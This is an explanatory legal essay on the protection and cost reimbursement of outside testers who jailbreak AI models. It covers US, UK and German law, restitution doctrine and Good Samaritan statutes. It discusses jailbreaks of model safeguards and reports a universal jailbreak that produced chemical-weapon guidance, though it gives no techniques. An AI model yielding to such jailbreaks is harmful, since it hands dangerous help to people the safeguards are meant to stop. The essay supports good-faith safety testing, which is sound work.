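# Legal protection and cost reimbursement for good-faith outside testers of AI systems

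## What outside testers of AI systems do, what it costs them and which laws they may break

Outside testers of AI systems look for flaws in a model without being employees or contractors of the company that developed it. They include academics, staff of non-profit organisations, artists, security professionals and hobbyists. Most use the model as ordinary customers, through a monthly chat subscription or a pay-per-use API, which lets a program send requests to the model. Their work is often called red teaming. In computer security, a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attacker, but in AI the term also covers outsiders who may have no permission.

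Much of this testing concerns jailbreaks. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help building a weapon, and many add filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes the model produce what those safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models (the most capable on the market). They add that a developer who learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it.

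The tester's findings are therefore useful to the developer and the public, but the developer did not ask for them, has often promised no payment, and usually forbids the testing in its terms. This raises the legal question of what the law gives someone who helps uninvited, and the practical question of whether repaying a tester's costs would change what the tester does with a finding. Both questions concern good-faith testers, who test to find and fix flaws, take care to avoid harm, and do not plan extortion or misuse. The US Department of Justice adopted a similar definition for security research in 2022, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) extended it to any behaviour that a developer's usage policy normally disallows.

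### Why developers' own tests miss flaws

Developers test their models before release and invite some outsiders to help. Longpre and colleagues give several reasons why this leaves gaps. A company's safety team may be too small and too similar in background to represent hundreds of millions of users around the world. The company chooses which outsiders to invite, and an auditor chosen by the firm it audits has a conflict of interest. Outsiders also cannot reproduce most of the internal test results that companies publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a developer that advertises how well its model withstands attack has an incentive not to admit that someone broke it, because the admission would be embarrassing.

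Outside testers usually see only the model's final output, so when a request fails they often cannot tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the output or the interface cut the answer short. Their work adds to internal testing but could hardly replace it. Still, they have found leaks of private data, flaws in image generators and many jailbreaks in systems already on sale, which is fairly direct evidence that internal testing had missed these problems or had not led to a fix.

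### What a tester spends

The most visible cost is the usage fee. A search for a jailbreak may take thousands of API requests, and testers pay for the failed ones too. Testers who use a chat product pay for a subscription instead. If the developer closes the account, the tester may lose the rest of the subscription and has to pay for a new one, sometimes with a different card and email address.

Published figures for these costs are scarce. Longpre and colleagues write that suspensions without refunds quickly add up to "hundreds of dollars". Their example is the artist Reid Southen, who opened two more accounts with the image generator Midjourney to finish a project and lost both, along with the fees. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), objected that the claim came with no supporting source and no comparison with an ordinary research budget. That is a fair objection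 to the figure, but a ban can do more harm than the loss of a subscription fee, because many researchers need the same account for other work. It can also limit the research. According to the Copyright Office, *Masterkey*, a study of chatbot safeguards, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment after repeated attempts led to a suspension.

Testing also takes time, and the work continues after the tester finds a flaw, because the tester must write it up and find someone at the company who will read the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach personal contacts to get attention, and most testers have no such contacts.

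Legal advice can be expensive, and lawyers typically charge by the hour, but *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists several sources of free help, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights non-profit, and law clinics at Harvard and New York University. The guide also warns academics against relying on their university's lawyers, who act for the university and may treat any legal risk as a reason to stop the research.

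A hypothetical tester working alone spends $1,200 on usage fees and 60 hours of evenings and weekends, and finds a universal jailbreak that works on two developers' models. Neither developer asked for the work. At a modest $20 an hour, the time is worth another $1,200, so a scheme that repays only the fees would cover half of the tester's costs.

### The three main legal risks in the United States

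Testers of AI systems face three legal risks. One comes from contract law and can lead only to a civil case, in which a private party, such as a company, sues for money or for an order to stop. The other two come from federal statutes that allow civil cases and also criminal ones, in which the government prosecutes and a conviction can bring a fine or prison.

Almost every tester risks breaching the terms of service. Opening an account normally means accepting a contract that includes a usage policy with a list of forbidden uses. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), these include attempts to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. Courts enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms less readily than contracts people enter into deliberately, such as non-disclosure agreements, but a tester who created an account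 will find it hard to deny having agreed. Park and Albert explain that a company more often disables the account than sues, because damages for a minor breach are typically small, lawsuits are expensive, and suing individuals looks bad. A company may occasionally sue at a loss to deter others. The likeliest penalty for the invented tester is therefore losing access to both models.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. Courts disagreed for years over whether breaking the rules of use was enough to violate it. The U.S. Supreme Court settled much of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used a valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money, against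 his department's policy. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken the CFAA. On its reading, SCOTUSblog explains, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off-limits to that person, such as particular files, folders or databases. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that someone either can or cannot enter a system, or a part of it. "Without authorization" describes an outside hacker who has no right to enter the system at all. A person who is allowed to access information does not exceed authorised access by doing so for a bad reason. The Court worried that the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of people who break an employer's computer-use policy.

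This reasoning favours an AI tester who uses their own paid account, because the gate is up (they are allowed in) and only what they type is forbidden. Park and Albert conclude that using authorised access for an unauthorised purpose generally does not violate the CFAA, though it may breach a contract. Some courts have treated a contractual ban together with a cease-and-desist letter (a written demand to stop) as a sign that authorisation has ended, so a tester who opens a new account after such a letter probably runs more risk than one who jailbreaks a model for the first time. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not spell out how a wrongdoer must get round a closed gate. A developer could try to argue that a model's safeguards are themselves a gate.

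To sue under the CFAA, a company must plausibly claim at least $5,000 of harm, regardless of what the tester spent. Some courts count the company's cost of investigating and responding, which could reach $5,000 within days if a few engineers work on it. Since *Van Buren*, other courts have counted only technical harm. In 2022, the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people who do only good-faith security research, but that guidance does not bind the courts or prevent companies from suing.

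Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A person can violate it without infringing any copyright, and most courts do not accept fair use as a defence. A violation is a crime only if it is wilful and committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A tester working for a reward fits that wording better than one who only recovers expenses, although prosecutors have generally pursued commercial sellers of tools for bypassing access controls.

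In 2024 the Copyright Office considered whether to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from section 1201, and concluded that the section probably does not cover the common methods. A measure "effectively controls access" only if users must apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. A model's safeguards have no such requirement, since a nearly endless variety of prompts passes through them, and the Office saw nothing in the record to suggest that the system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other. Opening a new account after a ban does not bypass the login, because the new credentials are valid. The Office took a similar view of getting around limits on the rate of requests. Breaking into the login system itself could still violate the section.

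The Office therefore recommended against an exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final rule, adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The outcome gives testers a good argument in court but no guarantee of protection. Other research techniques may still create liability, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Views within the government also differed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that the Office consults, thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention. Still, the Office seems right that the main obstacle for testers is the company's control over a closed system, since an exemption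 from copyright law would not have reopened any suspended accounts.

Britain's counterpart to the CFAA is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which is meant to secure computer material against unauthorised access or modification. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, asked a House of Commons committee to require a review of whether legitimate researchers need a statutory defence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). Computer Weekly reported that by May the government had announced it would reform the Act through its National Security Bill. A spokesperson for CyberUp, the campaign behind the change, told The Record that the reform should be judged by whether it delivers a clear and workable defence.

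### Protection, permission and payment

People who call for "protecting" or "supporting" outside testers may mean any of four things. One is immunity from suit, which means that a tester will not face a legal claim over the work. A statute can grant immunity, and a company can offer something close to it through a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing within stated limits. The promise covers only the company's own claims, so it does not bind prosecutors or another developer whose model has the same flaw.

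Permission to test protects testers more than a promise not to sue, because it makes the access authorised and removes the breach of contract. A company that promises only not to sue may still close the tester's account, so Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a separate technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend accounts for good-faith testing.

Reimbursement repays only the costs that a tester incurred, while a reward depends on the value of the finding. Suppose a developer offers $10,000 for a universal jailbreak. The invented tester, who spent $1,200 on usage fees, would gain $8,800 if the developer accepted the report and lose the $1,200 otherwise. Reimbursement would cover the fees but not the 60 hours of work. A funder could also reimburse people who searched carefully and found nothing.

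Payment and legal protection do not always come together. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws, but Park and Albert caution that it does not stop the company from taking legal action unless it includes a safe harbour. A safe harbour alone does not cover testers' costs.

### Reporting and disclosure

Reporting means privately telling the developer, or a body that coordinates fixes, about a flaw. Disclosure means making the flaw known to the public, to governments or to other developers. Software security researchers combine the two in coordinated disclosure, where the finder reports the flaw first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay, usually 90 days. Reporting first matters for a jailbreak because anyone who reads a working method before the fix can use it. But if disclosure never follows, users and other developers whose systems have the same weakness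 don't find out about it.

The hypothetical tester can stay silent, report or publish. Staying silent avoids drawing attention to the breach of terms but leaves both models vulnerable to anyone else who finds the method. Reporting means admitting to each company that the tester broke its rules, and the company may not act on the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If one developer requires a non-disclosure agreement before accepting the report, as some programmes did in 2026, the tester may lose the freedom to warn the other. Publishing would reach both developers at once and earn the tester public credit, but it would also give the method to everyone else. None of these choices would return the tester's $1,200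 unless a developer runs a paying programme and accepts the finding.

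## Repayment for help nobody asked for: Roman, civil and common law

A storm tears a hole in the roof of a house while the owner is abroad and out of contact. More rain is coming, so a neighbour hires a roofer and pays $1,200 for the repair. The owner later refuses to reimburse the neighbour. In much of continental Europe, the neighbour can recover the money if the repair was sensible and the owner would probably have wanted it. Wonnell (1998), in a survey of the economics of restitution, uses almost the same case to illustrate the continental rule. In England and the United States, the owner traditionally owes nothing, although courts have made many exceptions.

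Restitution is the law that makes people give back or pay for benefits they should not keep for free. The neighbour needs it because there was no contract and the owner did nothing wrong that would support a claim for damages. An outside tester who spends $1,200 finding a jailbreak is in a similar position if the developer never promised to pay, though the tester's claim is weaker than the neighbour's under either system.

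### The Roman rule and its elements

The continental rule comes from the Roman law of *negotiorum gestio*, roughly "the management of affairs". *Officiousness* (Hope, 1929) quotes the emperor Justinian's sixth-century legal textbook, the *Institutes*, which explains that people sometimes have to leave suddenly without appointing anyone to look after their affairs, and that nobody would step in without a legal right to recover their expenses. The absent person could also sue a helper who had managed things badly.

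The rule's original setting was narrower than its modern one. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, traces the rule to social duties between close associates, or between masters and their clients. Typical cases involved managing someone's property, going to court for them or repairing a dilapidated house. Rescue from physical danger became the standard example only much later, under the influence of eighteenth-century ideas about natural law.

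The affair must belong to someone else. Mending the owner's roof clearly qualifies, but the neighbour may also have a stake in it, for instance if the houses share a wall and the damp would spread. Under Hope's summary of the Roman conditions, a helper with their own interest can recover only if they could not have protected that interest without stepping into the other person's affairs.

The helper must also intend to act for the owner. Roman law further required the helper to intend, at the time, to reclaim the expense, so a neighbour who paid the roofer as a present could not demand the money after a later quarrel. Jansen writes that many European courts use the doctrine mainly to distribute burdens fairly, and on that approach the helper's motive, altruistic or not, is irrelevant.

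The help must be useful, and courts traditionally judge this by how things stood when the helper acted. Aitken's *Negotiorum Gestio and the Common Law* quotes the scholar Wouter de Vos, who says the helper can claim repayment whether the affair turns out well or badly, as long as it was usefully begun. If a second storm destroys the whole house a week later, the neighbour can still claim the $1,200.

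Finally, the helper must respect the owner's wishes. If the owner had told the neighbour to leave the roof alone, the neighbour could recover nothing under the Roman rule. If the owner had expressed no view, the test in modern systems is what the owner would probably have wanted.

A successful helper can recover expenses but traditionally not a fee. Jansen explains that many European courts began in the twentieth century to pay professionals for their work, on the intuition that nobody should accept certain services for free, especially expert help in an emergency. French and German judges have since become more restrictive, partly because of unwanted medical treatment and partly because of people who search, unasked, for a dead person's heirs. Scots and French law do not recognise a claim for payment for the work, whereas German law can allow one. Austria's civil code, by contrast, presumes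 that interfering in another person's affairs is normally unlawful, and Austrian lawyers keep the doctrine narrow.

### How the German Civil Code works

Sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code contain a full modern version of the doctrine. In the English translation provided by Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice, the helper is the "voluntary agent" and the person helped is the "principal". Suppose the damaged house is in Germany and the repair costs €1,200.

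Section 677 covers anyone who handles another person's affairs without instructions or any other entitlement to do so. The neighbour must act as the owner's interests require, taking account of what the owner wants or would probably want. For example, a neighbour who knows that the owner plans to demolish the house next month should put up at most a cheap tarpaulin.

Section 681 requires the neighbour to notify the owner as soon as appropriate and to wait for the owner's decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. So if the owner answers the phone and no rain is forecast, the neighbour has to ask first.

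If the repair was in the owner's interest and matched the owner's real or presumed wishes, section 683 lets the neighbour claim expenses as if the owner had requested the job. Section 670 (*Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*) covers expenses that the helper "may consider to be necessary in the circumstances". The neighbour could therefore recover the full €1,200 even if a roofer in the next town would have charged €1,000, provided hiring the local one was reasonable at the time. Section 685 removes the claim if the neighbour did not intend to ask for the money back.

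A neighbour who acts against the owner's wishes is in a much worse position. Under section 678, a helper who should have realised that the owner would object must pay for any resulting damage, even if the helper did the work carefully. Under section 684, the owner must still hand over any gain under the general rules on unjust enrichment, but this may be far less than the neighbour spent. For example, an owner who is about to demolish the house gains almost nothing from a new roof. If the owner approves the repair afterwards, the neighbour can claim expenses as usual.

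Section 679 makes an exception that could matter for AI. The owner's refusal does not count if the owner has a duty whose fulfilment is in the public interest and would not have performed it in time without the help. The same applies to statutory duties to support someone, such as a child. If loose tiles hang over a busy pavement and the owner has a legal duty to make them safe, the neighbour can secure them and recover the expense even if the owner had said no.

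Under section 680 of the German Civil Code, someone who tries to avert imminent danger to the owner is liable only for intentional harm and gross negligence, so a neighbour who carelessly cracks a few tiles while helping in a storm need not pay for them. American Good Samaritan statutes give some rescuers comparable protection from lawsuits, but German law also gives the helper a right to repayment.

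### The common-law rule

English judges usually start from *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co*, an 1886 Court of Appeal decision. The owner of a life insurance policy had mortgaged it and later paid premiums to keep it in force. The court held that the owner could not recover those premiums from the proceeds of the policy's sale before the mortgage lender was paid. Lord Justice Bowen said that liabilities "are not to be forced upon people behind their backs" and that a person who spends work or money to preserve another's property gets no claim over the property and, from that fact alone, no right to repayment.

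That sentence goes well beyond the facts of the case. Hunter, in *Necessitous Intervention with Special Reference to Preservation of Property*, points out that the person who paid the premiums was trying to protect what he thought was his own interest, so he was not really a stranger helping out. Bowen's remarks about strangers were arguably unnecessary to the decision, and courts need not follow such remarks. But English and Canadian judges have followed them so often that Hunter accepts them as the law.

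Courts often call a helper who loses a claim for repayment an "officious intermeddler". Hope searched eight law dictionaries for "officious" and found no entry. Ordinary dictionaries gave him four ideas that seemed equally important: officious help is unrequested, forced on the recipient, of no benefit and unnecessary. Many courts had dropped the last two and asked only whether anyone had requested the help. The neighbour who saves a house from the rain is not officious in the ordinary sense, but would lose in such a court. Hope concluded that the similar word "volunteer" had become "a sort of tag or term of defeat". His criticism seems fair, because a court that uses the label this way assumes the answer it was supposed to reach.

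An older case shows how strict the rule can be. In *Nicholson v. Chapman* (1793), which Hunter discusses, a man found logs that the tide had carried away and moved them to safety. He refused to give them back until the owner paid his expenses. Chief Justice Eyre praised the deed and thought it deserved some recompense, but rejected the claim to hold the logs as security. He said it was perhaps better for the public if the reward for such acts depended on gratitude alone. Some writers think he ruled only on the right to keep the logs and left open whether the finder could have sued for his expenses.

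### Exceptions for doctors, carriers and salvors

Emergency medical care is the best-known American exception. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom*, decided by the Arkansas Supreme Court in 1907, a man named Harrison fractured his skull in a streetcar accident. A bystander called a doctor, who brought in a surgeon. They operated, but Harrison died without regaining consciousness. The two doctors claimed $2,000 from his estate. A lower court allowed $400, and a jury later awarded $650.

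Harrison's estate argued that there was no contract to enforce because he could not have agreed to one. The court accepted that any contract was a legal fiction, but held that courts had long used this fiction to make people pay for necessary help they were unable to request. The doctors could charge a reasonable fee even though the operation had failed. But the court overturned the $650 award because the proper fee was the same for "prince or pauper" and the jury had heard evidence of Harrison's wealth.

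*Cotnam* goes further than *negotiorum gestio* in one respect, since the doctors recovered a professional fee as well as any expenses. But their recovery depended on the patient being unconscious and in urgent need, and on the doctors normally charging for such work.

English courts have been more willing to order repayment where the helper already had a duty to look after the property. In *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), a railway company delivered a horse to a station and nobody collected it. The company could not reasonably have abandoned the horse, so it kept it at a livery stable for four months, then took it to the owner's farm and successfully sued for the stable charges.

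In *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), the UK Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an oil tanker. The shipowners had lawfully ended a hire contract because the customer had missed a payment, but the customer's cargo was still on board. Unloading it delayed the ship for 2.64 days. The owners recovered the market rate of hire and fuel costs. The majority relied mainly on a clause in the contract. But Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, held that the owners would have won without it, because they still had a duty to care for the cargo and no practical way to get rid of it.

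Sumption called Bowen's statement the general principle but said that the exceptions had "become more important than the rule". He also quoted an earlier judgment that distinguished a helper who already has a duty to care for the goods from "a mere stranger", who cannot make the owner pay for an unwanted benefit. The neighbour who mends a roof would normally be a stranger in this sense.

Agency of necessity is an older route to recovery, in which a court treats the helper as having had the owner's authority to act in an emergency. Hunter takes four conditions from a 1924 English case: the helper could not get instructions, the action was necessary, the action was reasonable, and the helper acted in the interests of those concerned. These conditions look much like those of *negotiorum gestio*, but the doctrine was meant for people who were already someone's agent. Hunter cites the complaint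 that courts have stretched it to cover people who were never agents.

Salvage at sea is the most generous exception. A person who saves a ship or its cargo from danger can claim payment out of the property saved. Bowen accepted this in *Falcke* and explained it by the needs of trade and the special dangers of the sea. Wonnell notes that successful salvors often receive a considerable fee, perhaps because professional rescuers have to invest in equipment before anyone needs rescuing.

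The limits of salvage can seem arbitrary. Aitken describes *The Goring*, in which rescuers claimed salvage for services in non-tidal waters. A divided Court of Appeal rejected the claim, regardless of the rescuers' effort or the value of what they saved, because the waters lay outside the old jurisdiction of the Admiralty court, which handled maritime cases. The House of Lords upheld the decision.

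The *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), from the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, groups the American exceptions by subject. Section 20 covers professional services that protect a person's life or health, section 21 covers action that protects property or economic interests, and section 22 covers performance of another person's duty. All three require circumstances that justified helping without a request. Under section 21, the help must also have been effective, and the helper recovers the lower of the loss avoided and a reasonable charge. If the $1,200 roof repair prevented only $800 of damage, the neighbour would recover $800. Under German law, the neighbour could recover the whole expense if it had been reasonable at the time.

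### Why common-law courts hesitate

One reason is that a duty to repay takes away the owner's freedom to refuse. The owner of the house might have preferred to let the roof leak and spend the money on something else. Hope replies that nobody who profits from a service, or avoids a loss because of it, would call the helper officious. This is convincing for the storm, where almost any owner would want the repair, but less so when people could reasonably disagree about whether the service was worth its price. Roman and German law deal with this problem by considering the particular owner's wishes, which protects owners better than relying on an outsider's view of what is good for them.

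A related reason is that the helper could often have made a bargain first. If the owner is at home, the neighbour can ring the bell and agree on a price. Wonnell argues that when people can easily make a deal, letting one of them act without consent and send a bill afterwards brings no gain in efficiency. When they cannot, because one is unconscious or abroad, the court can award what they would probably have agreed. Economists call that imagined agreement a hypothetical contract, and they say that a deal that is hard to arrange has high "transaction costs".

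William Landes and Richard Posner applied this idea to salvage in 1978. In Wonnell's summary, the payments in maritime law come close to the terms a ship's owner and rescuers would have agreed in advance if they had been able to negotiate. Wonnell adds that the same reasoning explains the doctors' fee in *Cotnam*. They received roughly the price a conscious patient would have agreed to pay. The fee did not depend on the benefit, since they were paid even though Harrison died, and they could not have charged the value of his life if they had saved him.

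On this account, a court that refuses to repay useful rescuers treats them unfairly and also discourages the next person from helping. Wonnell reports a concern that courts dismiss rescuers as intermeddlers too often, and that too few people attempt rescues as a result. That is plausible, but he gives no figures for how many rescues the rule prevents, and many people help in an emergency without thinking about the law. The incentive probably matters more for professionals, who decide in advance how much time and equipment to invest.

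The remaining difficulty is valuing the benefit. Wonnell discusses people who build on someone else's land by mistake. The landowner may gain much less than the builder spent, and may have no cash to pay. Help that prevents a loss is also hard to value, because nobody knows exactly what would have happened without it. Limiting the helper to reasonable expenses makes the sum easier to prove, but does not show that the owner gained that much. American section 21 therefore caps the claim at the loss avoided, while under German law the owner bears the risk of a reasonable but unsuccessful effort.

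Historical accident may also explain some of the resistance. Hope attributed it partly to the English temperament, an explanation that is hard to test, and partly to the long dominance of contract, which left judges with no clear idea of how someone could owe money without having promised it. Aitken argued instead that salvage, agency by ship's captains and payment for burying the dead survived because they began in the Admiralty and church courts, whose judges had trained in Roman law. He concluded that the exceptions have no common principle and that the list is closed.

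Sheehan (2006) reads the same cases more generously. In *Negotiorum Gestio*, he argues that the talk of officiousness is misleading and that English law does have a version of the doctrine, very different from the German one but similar to those of some other civil-law countries. John Dawson, whose 1961 article on the "altruistic intermeddler" Aitken quotes, instead saw a major difference between the common law and most of Western Europe in how they treat altruists. On Sheehan's account, helpers can recover their expenses and any loss they suffer while helping. They also have a defence to intentional torts (civil wrongs such as trespass), but remain liable for negligence. The neighbour who went onto the owner's land to fix the roof would therefore have a defence to a trespass claim.

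The UK Supreme Court's remark about the exceptions fits Sheehan's view better than Aitken's claim that the list is closed. Sumption suggested that the shipowners might also have succeeded in unjust enrichment, but left that larger question for another case. But his reasoning depended on a duty the shipowners already had, so it gives little help to a complete stranger outside an emergency.

### Analysis: could the tester recover the $1,200?

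This analysis applies these general rules to a hypothetical case and does not describe a court's decision about security research. The tester wants repayment of the $1,200 in usage fees, and perhaps something for the 60 hours, from two developers whose terms both forbid such testing.

A tester can meet the first requirement of *negotiorum gestio* because the security of a model is its developer's affair. Also wanting a publication or a job need not defeat the claim in a legal system that focuses mainly on the fair distribution of burdens. A bigger problem is whether the tester intended to claim repayment. Under section 685 of the German Civil Code, a hobbyist who tested for fun and thought of asking for repayment only after finding something has no claim. A tester who kept receipts and told the developer early on that they expected repayment would be in a better position.

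The tester could usually have asked first, because the developers are companies that are easy to contact. Section 681 would require the tester to contact them and wait for an answer, unless delay was dangerous. In an English court, the tester would not meet the requirement that instructions were impossible to get. The economic argument also weighs against repayment, because the parties could have agreed on a price before the tester started.

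Developers sometimes ignore such messages, even when the finding is serious, as Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI showed, but their silence is not consent. In an earlier case that the UK Supreme Court discussed, the owners of a wheat cargo gave the salvors no instructions. That silence helped the salvors because they already had the wheat in their care and a legal duty to preserve it. An outside tester has no comparable duty to the developer and can stop.

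**Was there an emergency?** The neighbour could see a hole in the roof, but the tester knew of no particular danger that required immediate action when the spending began. Nearly all of the $1,200 went on finding out whether there was a flaw. The finding may create urgency, since someone else could discover the same method and misuse it, but by then the tester only has to write a report, which costs little.

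People who search for heirs without being asked are therefore a closer comparison than the neighbour. Like the tester, they spend money on a search that may produce nothing, then ask someone who benefits from the result to pay them. French and German courts have retreated from generous awards in those cases, which weakens the tester's claim. The claim would be stronger if a working jailbreak was already circulating online and the tester spent $50 checking whether it worked on one more model before warning the developer. In that case the danger would be visible, the expense would be small and the developer would probably want to know.

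If a developer's terms forbid jailbreaking even for safety research, a court would probably treat them as a clear statement that the developer does not want the testing. The tester's claim for expenses under section 683 of the German Civil Code would then normally fail, and section 678 could even make the tester pay for damage caused by the testing. If engineers spent several days restoring a service that the tests had disrupted, the bill could exceed $1,200. In a common-law country, the contract would also give the court a reason not to use restitution to award a payment that the parties never agreed on.

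The tester could reply that a developer may ban jailbreaking mainly to stop misuse and still be glad to receive a private report, just as a shop can forbid customers to enter the stockroom and still want to know that it is on fire. But this argument supports the report more than the search that led to it. If the developer thanks the tester and fixes the flaw, the tester could argue that the developer approved the work afterwards, which under section 684 would restore the claim for expenses. The developer could answer that using the information did not mean approving the breach of its terms.

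Section 679 could allow a claim despite the refusal. The tester would have to identify a duty of the developer whose fulfilment is in the public interest, and show that the developer would not have fulfilled it in time without the tester's work. A specific legal duty to find or fix a certain kind of flaw might qualify if the developer had missed it, but a general hope that companies will make safe products probably would not. Even then, the tester would need to link the expenses to that duty. Section 22 of the American *Restatement* allows a similar claim for urgent performance of another's duty to the public, but a private report does not fix the model, which only the developer can do.

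A developer that fixes a universal jailbreak has probably gained something, but it is hard to say how much. The developer might already have known about the flaw, an employee might have found it the following week, or the flaw might never have caused harm. This uncertainty matters less under section 683, where the tester only has to show that the effort was in the developer's interest and the expense was reasonable. It matters a great deal under section 684, where the tester can claim only what the developer gained, and under the American rule that caps recovery at the loss avoided.

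When a jailbreak works on two developers' models, it is also unclear which developer pays. Suppose the tester spent the whole $1,200 on the first model, and the finished jailbreak then worked on the second at the first attempt. The second developer may benefit just as much, although its model cost almost nothing to test. Under section 686, a helper who mistakes the identity of the person helped still has a claim against the right one, but sections 677 to 687 contain no rule for dividing one expense between two beneficiaries.

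The hypothetical contract does not support the claim either, because a developer negotiating in advance might have agreed to pay for a valid finding but refused to fund an open-ended search. Wonnell also warns against generous awards where rescuers may have created the demand for their own services. A tester who finds a dangerous method and withholds the details until the developer pays comes close to creating such demand, and may no longer be acting in good faith.

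The tester would probably recover nothing in an ordinary English or American case. The same is likely in Germany unless the developer approved the work or section 679 applies. A successful German claim could cover the $1,200 in usage fees, including fees for failed requests that had seemed necessary at the time. Payment for the 60 hours would be harder to get, especially for an amateur, and French and Scots law would exclude it.

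The result changes if the developer asks for the work beforehand. In Germany, section 670 would then cover reasonable expenses directly if the arrangement was a mandate, the code's term for a job one person agrees to do for another without pay. In England or the United States, a binding promise to cover usage fees would give the tester a claim in contract, even if the tester found nothing.

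## Good Samaritan statutes: protection from lawsuits without payment

People who help without being asked risk losing the money they spend, and they may also be liable if they make an injury worse. Good Samaritan statutes, named after the biblical parable of a traveller who helps a wounded stranger, limit that liability. They mostly cover accidents and sudden illness, and they give the helper a defence if the injured person sues, but no right to payment.

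### Liability for a careless rescue

The common law generally imposes no duty to rescue, so a strong swimmer can watch a stranger drown without owing the family anything. But anyone who starts to help must take reasonable care, and may be liable for harm caused by failing to do so. In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), the California Supreme Court traced this difference to the distinction between misfeasance (acting badly) and nonfeasance (not acting). Early judges worried more about people who did harm than about people who did nothing, even if someone suffered badly as a result.

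The risk of a lawsuit gives a cautious bystander a reason not to help. Courts make some allowance for the pressure of an emergency when they decide what care was reasonable, but the helper may have to pay a lawyer before a court reaches that question. *Opinion No. 20-301*, from the California Attorney General's office (Bonta and Binsacca, 2022), describes Good Samaritan laws as the legislative response. These laws reduce or remove liability for people who offer aid without expecting payment.

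### *Van Horn v. Watson* and the amendment that followed

After a Halloween night out in 2004, Alexandra Van Horn was riding in a car that hit a kerb and a light pole at about 45 miles per hour. Lisa Torti, who was travelling in another car, stopped and pulled her out. Torti testified that she had seen smoke and liquid and feared the car would "blow up", but other witnesses saw no smoke. Van Horn was permanently paralysed and sued Torti for negligence, claiming that Torti had damaged her spinal cord by yanking her out "like a rag doll".

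Torti relied on section 1799.102 of California's Health and Safety Code, which at the time protected anyone who, in good faith and not for compensation, gave "emergency care at the scene of an emergency". The court held, by four votes to three, that the section covered only medical care. Torti did not argue that she had given medical care, so she had no immunity. The court did not decide whether she had been careless, and she could still have contested that.

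The majority relied on the section's place in a part of the code about emergency medical services, which defines an emergency as a situation where someone needs immediate medical attention. An early draft had also protected people who transport the injured, but legislators deleted those words. The majority added that a broader immunity would "largely gut" the common-law duty of care and make several narrower statutes pointless.

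Justice Marvin Baxter, dissenting on this issue, objected that the majority had inserted the word "medical", which the legislature had left out. On the majority's reading, he wrote, a passer-by who carried someone out of a burning building could be sued for injuring them in the rescue, but would be immune for harming the same person while resuscitating them on the pavement. His example is hard to answer as a matter of policy, since the person has to get out of the building before anyone can resuscitate them. Most commentators also disliked the ruling, although Sebok (2009), in *The California Supreme Court Holds that Good Samaritans Providing Nonmedical Aid*, defended the policy behind it.

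A member of the state assembly introduced a bill five days after the decision. The bill, the California Legislature's *AB 83* (2009), took effect the following August as an urgent measure. It applied only to lawsuits filed from then on, so it did not protect Torti.

### Section 1799.102 clause by clause

Subdivision (a) of the amended section covers medical, law enforcement and emergency personnel, and subdivision (b) covers all other helpers. Subdivision (b) therefore covers an ordinary driver who stops to help at a crash, even one without first-aid training.

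The helper must act "in good faith". The section does not define the phrase, but its ordinary meaning is an honest intention to help. Someone who pulls a passenger from a wreck to steal a wallet would not qualify.

The statute now protects "emergency medical or nonmedical care or assistance". This reverses the result in *Van Horn* for later cases, because removing someone from a car is plainly assistance, even if it is not medical.

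The help must take place at "the scene of an emergency", which excludes emergency departments and other places that usually offer medical care. Bonta and Binsacca concluded that the legislature had kept the old definition of an emergency, so someone at the scene must still need immediate medical attention, or emergency or public safety staff must see a potential need for it. In response to a state senator's question, they said that the governor's declaration of a state of emergency would not be enough, because it can concern something like a fruit-fly infestation, which does not create a need for medical care.

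Subdivision (b) grants no immunity for "gross negligence or willful or wanton misconduct". Gross negligence is roughly an extreme departure from ordinary care. A driver who clumsily lifts a passenger out of a car, honestly but mistakenly believing it is about to burn, has probably been negligent at most, but one who drags the passenger out by one arm after a paramedic has warned of a spinal injury might well be grossly negligent. Subdivision (a) contains no such limit, so an off-duty doctor who helps without pay has broader protection than the driver.

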